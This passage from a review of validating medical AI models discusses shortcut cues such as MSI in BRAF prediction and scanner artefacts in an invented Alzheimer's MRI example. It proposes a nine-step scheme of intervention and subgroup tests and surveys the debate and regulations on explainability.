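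A correlated marker is more dangerous when the missed patients have something in common. If a hospital used the hypothetical MSI detector to decide which patients to test for BRAF mutations, it would test 170 patients and find 80 mutations. The 20 missed mutations would all be in tumours without MSI, and cancers with this combination are particularly aggressive, according to *Aligning computational pathology with clinical practice for colorectal cancer*. Confirming every positive prediction in the laboratory would not find these mutations, because the hospital would not test patients with negative predictions.

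According to the same review, doctors also use BRAF tests after finding MSI to help identify Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer. A model that detects only MSI would give the same BRAF prediction for all these patients. In both situations, the doctor already knows or could find out the MSI status and needs the model to provide further information. Unlike the overall AUC, the AUC within the subgroup measures whether the model does this.

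Researchers also disagree about whether MSI is a confounder at all. Gustav and colleagues describe the appearance of tumours with MSI as "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", meaning the combined effect of several alterations that tend to occur together. Some of the biology supports them. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* describes a pathway in which a BRAF mutation comes first and leads to chemical changes that switch off other genes. When these include a DNA repair gene, MSI follows. The appearance of MSI in such a tumour is therefore real, though indirect, evidence of the BRAF mutation. Comparing only tumours with the same MSI status would remove some of this evidence.

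But MSI and BRAF mutations can each occur without the other. MSI predicts a response to immunotherapy, while tumours with the most common BRAF mutation are treated with drugs that block the mutated protein, so a model that mixes them up could lead a doctor to choose the wrong drug. Dawood and colleagues want future models to learn what each marker causes in the tissue. For validation, it may be enough for the model to work in every subgroup in which doctors would rely on it.

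### Stating an explanation so that it can fail

Subgroup testing starts from a specific suspicion, such as that a BRAF model detects MSI. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) propose treating every explanation of a model as a claim to be tested. They regard a heat map as only a measurement, and define an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language about what the model does, which must predict the model's output on new images. The hypothesis should be possible to prove wrong and hard to change without losing its predictive power, and its acceptance shouldn't depend on who proposed it.

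They tried this on a published model that predicts the risk of death from colorectal cancer. Based on its developers' analyses, they hypothesised that the model gives higher scores to patches with disorganised, fast-growing tumour cells or with tumour invading fat, and lower scores to well-organised tissue and immune cells. They then built a slide viewer that runs the model on any patch the user selects. The user can move the selected square slightly to bring a feature into view, without editing the image, and see how the score changes.

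The tests supported only one of the three parts. As predicted, the score rose consistently when fat cells mixed with tumour cells came into view. But it also rose when healthy glands came into view, and glands elsewhere often had high scores. In another example, the score rose as immune cells appeared, although many other areas with immune cells had low scores.

These tests use real tissue, which avoids the artificial edges that masking creates. However, moving a square of fixed size removes tissue on one side as it adds tissue on the other, so the score might have risen because of what was removed. Moving the square the same distance in places where the feature doesn't enter it would control for this. The researchers also chose the examples, so the tests can disprove a claim that something always happens but can't show how often it does.

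To compare whole explanations, the researchers used GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI. It first described a patch in words, then used this description and an explanation of the risk model to predict whether the risk model's score was high or low. The AUC in the next table measures how well these predictions matched the risk model's actual scores. A high AUC therefore means that the explanation describes the risk model well, even if the risk model is wrong about patients. The test used 132 patches from 15 slides. The researchers also calculated the AUC for the patches with more extreme scores, which should be easier to predict.

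| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 81 patches with more extreme scores | 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise the score, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise the score, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| The detailed hypothesis | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

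The absurd explanation scored close to chance, and reversing the simple explanation reversed its result, so GPT-4o was following the explanations it received. But the detailed hypothesis did no better than a single sentence about tumour and immune cells. The differences are far smaller than the uncertainty, about 0.1 for the 29 most extreme patches. The method can therefore be used to separate a sensible explanation from nonsense, but not to choose between two sensible ones. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because GPT-4o might have misread the tissue. Schirris and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept, tested on one model and a small set of hand-picked patches.

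Applying this approach to the BRAF problem would also require choosing test cases carefully. The explanations "the model detects BRAF mutations" and "the model detects MSI" predict the same output for 890 of the 1,000 invented tumours, so both would score well on a random sample. Only the 110 tumours with just one of the markers can show which explanation is wrong. Moving a square across a slide would not help much either, since both alterations are usually present throughout the tumour.

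## What the cases require of a validation scheme

The BRAF models, like those in the earlier cases, needed a test suited to their particular cue. For each case, the table lists what first suggested the misleading cue and what later confirmed it.

| Model | Misleading cue | Held-out test | External test | What revealed the cue | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk score | Asthma, which lowered the predicted risk | Missed it | None reported | A readable rule, later a curve | Doctors' knowledge of intensive care, without an experiment |
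| COVID-19 X-ray detector | Side markers, image borders, shoulder position | Missed it (AUC 0.99) | AUC fell to 0.76, cause unclear | Attribution maps and translated films | Swapping markers and moving shoulders on a few films, with random patches as a control |
| Horse classifier | Source text on the photograph | Missed it | None reported | An attribution map | Removing the text and pasting it onto a car |
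| Linear brain decoder | A channel with noise but no signal, which misleads people who read the weights | No fault to find, since the channel improves the decoder | None reported | Comparing weights with activation patterns | A proof, and simulations with a known signal |
| Alzheimer's MRI classifier | Edge of the skull-stripped brain | Missed it (AUC 0.82) | AUC fell to 0.73, cause unclear | Attribution maps | Only partly, by training new networks on near-silhouettes |
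| Skin-lesion classifiers | Tint, hair, surrounding skin | Missed it | Low scores, cause unclear | Counterfactual images that dermatologists described | Tinting all images; no separate test of the other cues |
| Alzheimer's speech model | Background noise | Missed it (97% accuracy) | None reported | High accuracy on silence | Reducing the noise, after which silence was nearly useless |
| Vision-language models | Wording of the question | Benchmarks missed it | None reported | Asking the questions without images | Only partly, by supplying another patient's X-ray |
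| BRAF model for tissue slides | MSI | Missed it | Missed it (AUC 0.81) | The known association between the two markers | A lower AUC among tumours with the same MSI status |

No held-out test exposed a cue. Scores on external data fell in some cases, but the drop was never enough to identify the cause. The BRAF models did about as well on German patients as on British ones. In most of the other cases, the first clue came from explanations. The best confirmation came from changing the input or the data and measuring the effect.

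The table includes only cases in which researchers found something and published it, so it can't show how often a model passes every check and still relies on a shortcut.

### How the kind of cue determines the test

A side marker is an identifiable object in one place on the film, so a developer can cut it out and paste in another. Background noise and scanner contrast are spread over the whole input, so developers have to process the whole recording or image, or vary how often the cue occurs with the disease, as in the experiment with two photoacoustic devices of the same model.

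A side marker is never evidence of disease, so any effect it has on the diagnosis is a fault. Asthma, MSI and brain shrinkage are real medical facts. Whether a model may use them depends on the decision it is meant to support, so no test of the model can settle the question.

Swaps and subgroup tests can only check a cue that someone already suspects. Researchers already suspected MSI, but nobody suspected the source text on the horse pictures until a map highlighted it. Finding unsuspected cues is the best reason to include explanations in validation, but explanations failed to do this in the experiment with hospital tags on hand X-rays. Removing the evidence works without a suspected cue, but only if developers know where the evidence is.

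### The scheme in order

None of the studies used all of the following steps, but each step either resolved one of the cases or would have prevented a wrong conclusion.

1. List the intended features and the forbidden cues before anyone sees an explanation. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, name confirmation bias as a known problem: people more readily believe explanations that fit what they already think. The list should give the direction of each effect, because a list that only named asthma would have missed the error in the pneumonia model. It should also name inputs that the model may use only to correct others, such as age in the blood-pressure example.

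2. Set pass and fail limits, also in advance. They should state how far a forbidden cue may move the output and how well the model must do in each subgroup. Developers who see the results first can always decide that an effect is small enough.

3. Audit the data for attributes that predict the label and that a model could recognise. This is cheap and can prevent a shortcut before training, but it covers only recorded attributes.

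4. Choose an explanation method that has already found known answers in the same kind of data. SmoothGrad was the best method on brain scans and did worse on photographs. The known answers should include a competing shortcut, because a method that finds one signal may miss a second.

5. Run the method on many inputs and write down the results as hypotheses that could turn out to be false. "The model looks at the corner" is too vague. "Replacing the marker will lower the output" can fail. As the watermark retest showed, a bright area alone proves little.

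6. Test each hypothesis by intervention, with a control, on the whole test set and not just on a few examples, as in the COVID-19 study.

7. Remove the evidence and see what the model can still do, then test it within subgroups. These tests can catch cues that the explanations missed, including diffuse ones and real biology.

8. Validate the model on data in which the suspected cues no longer go with the label. An external hospital with the same habits as the first one would let the shortcut pass.

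9. Repeat the tests after every update to the model or to the software that prepares its input. Skull-stripping changed what the Alzheimer's networks could exploit, and the curves of the pneumonia model shift when someone adds or removes a variable.

### An invented example: an Alzheimer's MRI classifier

Everything in this example is invented. A company has trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI scans. Memory clinics would use it to decide who needs further tests. The company has 1,000 scans of patients and 1,000 of healthy people, and held out a fifth of each group. Scanner A, in a memory clinic, produced 80 percent of the patients' scans and 20 percent of the healthy people's. Scanner B, in a research centre, produced the rest. The AUC on the held-out scans is 0.89.

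The company's experts list three intended features: a shrunken hippocampus, a thin cortex and enlarged ventricles, all of which should raise the probability of disease. The model is allowed to use age and head size to correct these measurements. It must not use information about the scanner or anything outside the brain, except to measure head size.

They also require the model to detect at least 75 percent of patients and clear at least 45 percent of healthy people on each scanner, with the 95 percent confidence intervals above these values. Moving a person from one scanner to the other may change the log odds by no more than 0.3 on average.

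The audit flags the scanner. Knowing which machine took a scan reduces the uncertainty about the diagnosis by 0.28 bits, more than five times the highest value in the audit of skin images. A separate network can recognise the scanner almost every time. Labelling everyone scanned with scanner A as sick and everyone scanned with scanner B as healthy would be right 80 percent of the time and have an AUC of 0.80.

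To choose an explanation method, the company adds two cues to healthy people's scans, a smaller hippocampus and a dark strip near the neck. It trains some test models to use one cue and others to use both. It keeps a method that highlights both cues when a model uses both and doesn't highlight the strip when a model ignores it.

On the real classifier, this method highlights the hippocampus in most scans and a strip near the neck in about half. The strip is darker in scans from scanner A. The company now hypothesizes that shrinking the hippocampus will raise the output, and that darkening the strip in a scan from scanner B will also raise it.

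Both are true. Digitally shrinking the hippocampus raises the log odds by 0.6 on average, compared with 0.1 for a similar change elsewhere in the brain. Pasting in a strip from scanner A raises them by 1.9, compared with 0.1 for a strip from another person's scan on scanner B. A rise of 1.9 increases a probability of 20 percent to 63 percent.

The company then scans 30 volunteers on both machines, and twice on scanner A as a control. The log odds are 2.8 higher on scanner A than on scanner B, while the two scans on scanner A differ by 0.1. Someone with a probability of 20 percent on scanner B would have about 80 percent on scanner A. The strip accounts for roughly two-thirds of this difference, so cropping it out would leave about a third.

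The company also blanks out the brain and trains a new model on what remains. This model's AUC is 0.80, the same as that of a rule that uses only the scanner, so the rest of the head probably contains no other strong cue.

The subgroup test at first looks reassuring. Among scans from a single machine, the classifier's AUC is 0.76. But its errors at the usual threshold of 50 percent are very unevenly distributed:

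| Held-out scans | Patients detected | Healthy people cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 155 of 160 | 8 of 40 |
| Scanner B | 8 of 40 | 155 of 160 |

The classifier is correct for 326 of the 400 people (81.5 percent), hardly more than the rule that uses only the scanner. The AUC within each group doesn't show this because the scanner adds about the same amount to every score on that machine, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In the BRAF example, the subgroup AUC was enough because the model that detected only MSI did no better than chance within a subgroup. This classifier does better than chance within each group, so the company needs to look at the error rates as well.

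Finally, the company tests the classifier at a third hospital, which has both makes of scanner and used each for equal shares of patients and healthy people. The AUC is 0.66. It would have been 0.89 again at a hospital that split its patients between the scanners in the same way as in the original data.

The company rejects the model because it does not meet the limits for either error rate or for the effect of the scanner. It decides against a separate threshold for each machine because that would not help a clinic with a third make of scanner. Instead, it collects 960 more training scans so that each machine supplies equal numbers of patients and healthy people, then retrains the classifier and lowers its threshold to detect more patients.

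The retrained model has an AUC of 0.76 on held-out scans, and switching scanners changes the volunteers' log odds by only 0.1. On new scans from the third hospital, it detects 164 of 200 patients on scanner A and 163 of 200 on scanner B. It correctly classifies 107 of 200 healthy people on scanner A and 105 of 200 on scanner B. The model also passes the other checks, so the company takes it into a clinical trial, although its AUC is 0.13 lower than the rejected model's.

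The company could have discovered the fault without a heat map, because the audit had already flagged the scanner. If nobody had recorded which machine took each scan, the strip might have been the only clue.

### Whether explanation is needed at all

Researchers disagree about whether validation should include explanation, and each side would drop different parts of the scheme.

Caruana, who led the pneumonia study, would go further than the scheme and require a model that experts can read and edit. According to Grote, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds a similar position, arguing that explanations of opaque models are often unfaithful to them and that readable models need not be less accurate. With a readable model, developers could skip the search for an explanation method. They would still need the other tests, because a weight that experts can read may still belong to a confounder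 or a suppressor.

Cinà and colleagues defend explanation for opaque models too. They accept that it can't replace rigorous evaluation but argue that it can make evaluation more efficient. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and many fail. If an explanation shows that a model is clinically implausible, developers can drop the model before a trial begins.

The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view. According to Grote, London argues that medicine and machine learning both produce tools that work before anyone understands why, and that explanations based on incomplete knowledge often mislead. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows if trials have shown a benefit. London would require the same evidence for models, preferably from randomized trials. On this view, developers could keep the performance measurements and drop the list of intended features, the explanation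 method and the hypotheses drawn from it.

London is right that validation should test whether patients do better, but none of the scheme's nine steps does this. An accurate diagnosis doesn't always lead to better treatment, so a model that passes all nine steps still needs a trial.

But a trial alone can harm patients before it reveals a fault. A trial that sent low-risk pneumonia patients home might have exposed the asthma problem, but only after patients with asthma had gone without intensive care. The researchers on the pneumonia project found the problem by reading a rule, before anyone was at risk. Developers can know without an explanation that data on treated patients are unsuitable for deciding whom to leave untreated, but these researchers became worried about their neural networks only when they read the rule.

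Grote's main objection is that trial results carry over less well for models than for drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant patient groups, doctors often assume that the effect will be similar elsewhere, though philosophers dispute how far this is true. A model may perform differently at another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a model for diabetic eye disease that did better than specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable. This weakens the comparison with drugs, but it is a better argument for testing models locally than for explaining them, because a heat map made during development would not have shown that the hospital's lighting was poor.

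In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) also defend opaque models, arguing that doctors can be justified in trusting a model's results if the process behind them is reliable. For them, evidence of reliability consists of tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results aren't an artefact of the model, a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgment. They stress that a reliable result doesn't by itself justify a treatment, because doctors and patients still have to weigh risks and values.

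Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining an opaque model only moves the problem. The explanation comes from another algorithm, which may be just as opaque, so one would need a further reason to believe it. This is a serious objection to accepting a heat map at face value. Under the scheme, developers first score the explanation method on tasks with known answers, which is the kind of evidence Durán and Jongsma accept for models. They then test the hypotheses drawn from its explanations on the model itself. If swapping a marker changes the diagnosis, that result holds even if the map that suggested the swap came from an unreliable method.

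It isn't clear which steps Durán and Jongsma would drop. They write in their abstract that their approach "does not require transparency", but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a model is reliable. Their check for artefacts also overlaps with intervention tests. Grote finds their conditions promising but too vague, since the conditions don't specify how accurate or robust a medical model has to be.

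In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) focus mainly on decisions about individual patients. They warn that current explanations can fail in ways that cause problems for such decisions. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve the same goals, and caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use.

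Jabbour's trial supports their concern, but the scheme gives explanations to developers and auditors, not to clinicians. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can be useful for judging a model as a whole. The remaining dispute is whether ordinary external validation is enough. The BRAF models are evidence that it isn't, because they passed external validation while depending heavily on MSI. Someone would have to suspect this dependence before choosing external data that would expose it.

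Critics also object that explanations added after training only approximate what a model does. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends their value against this criticism. An approximation is easier to accept in the scheme than in patient care, because the scheme uses it only to decide what to test. If a map wrongly highlights a marker, the intervention test will show no effect, and the developers will have lost some time. Missing a marker does more harm, because the developers then depend on the evidence-removal, subgroup and external tests to catch it.

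Grote raises a problem for the scheme's first step. Medical knowledge is incomplete, and many diseases have no known reliable signs, so experts may be unable to say whether a feature is a real sign or a coincidence. He discusses a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Its developers checked whether it could also predict known signs of kidney injury, and they set individual inputs to zero to see how the prediction changed. Grote considers these checks useful but no guarantee, because the model has so many inputs. Gaps in medical knowledge will also often leave the list of intended features incomplete. The list of forbidden cues is easier to write, because experts can rule out a cue such as the make of the hospital's equipment without fully understanding kidney disease.

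How much of the scheme is worth applying depends on the model. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2021), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, say that explanations can help clinicians verify which features a model used but can't guarantee that the model is sound. They also say explanations may not be worth providing if a model has little impact or has already been shown to work. Blackman (2025) reviews the arguments and finds a compelling case against opaque models that act autonomously, but not against every medical model that lacks an explanation. Cinà and colleagues similarly think that software for reconstructing images might not need explanation, while a model that predicts complications might.

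### What rules and reporting standards ask for

The EU's AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for hospitals and other users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A developer might satisfy this with clear instructions and information about the system's accuracy and limits, without testing whether the model relies on a scanner or a marker. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

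The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical models as devices. Grote points out that they go through the same evaluation process as devices such as ultrasound machines, which fits London's view that models need no special standard. The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data and report its performance, including in subgroups of patients.

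TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers about models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It covers what researchers should report about their data, methods and results, so a paper can follow it even if nobody tested which features the model uses.

None of these documents appears to require such a test. The closest is a proposal by four FDA employees. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, suggest that developers publish a scorecard for any explanation that a medical device provides. It has four criteria:

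- consistency, or whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly
- plausibility, or whether it matches what experts would highlight
- fidelity, or whether it reflects what the model actually does
- usefulness, or whether it helps clinicians do their task

Lago and colleagues tried the first three on 150 artificial mammograms, half with a lesion at a known position. They compared two kinds of heat map for a network that detects lesions. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see how the output changes, was more plausible and more faithful than Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's main patterns of activity. The heat maps also changed noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, even where the network's accuracy stayed stable.

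The scorecard evaluates the explanation, not the model. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy people using patient information in the image's background. A heat map that highlighted this information would be implausible but faithful, and it would be the most valuable map possible for someone validating the classifier.

This makes the order of the criteria a problem. Lago and colleagues recommend checking plausibility before fidelity and testing with clinicians only the explanations that pass both. If developers applied this filter to a model that relies on a shortcut, they could discard the map that reveals the shortcut. They can avoid this by scoring plausibility only on a model they already know uses the right features. The framework also sets no pass mark, leaving developers to define and justify limits for each application.

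Cinà and colleagues think explanation methods may not be mature enough for regulators to require a particular one. They suggest letting developers choose a method, as long as they justify the choice. Regulators could ask for an intervention test of known cues, such as the scanner or the side marker, without waiting for better explanation methods, because the test measures the model's output directly.
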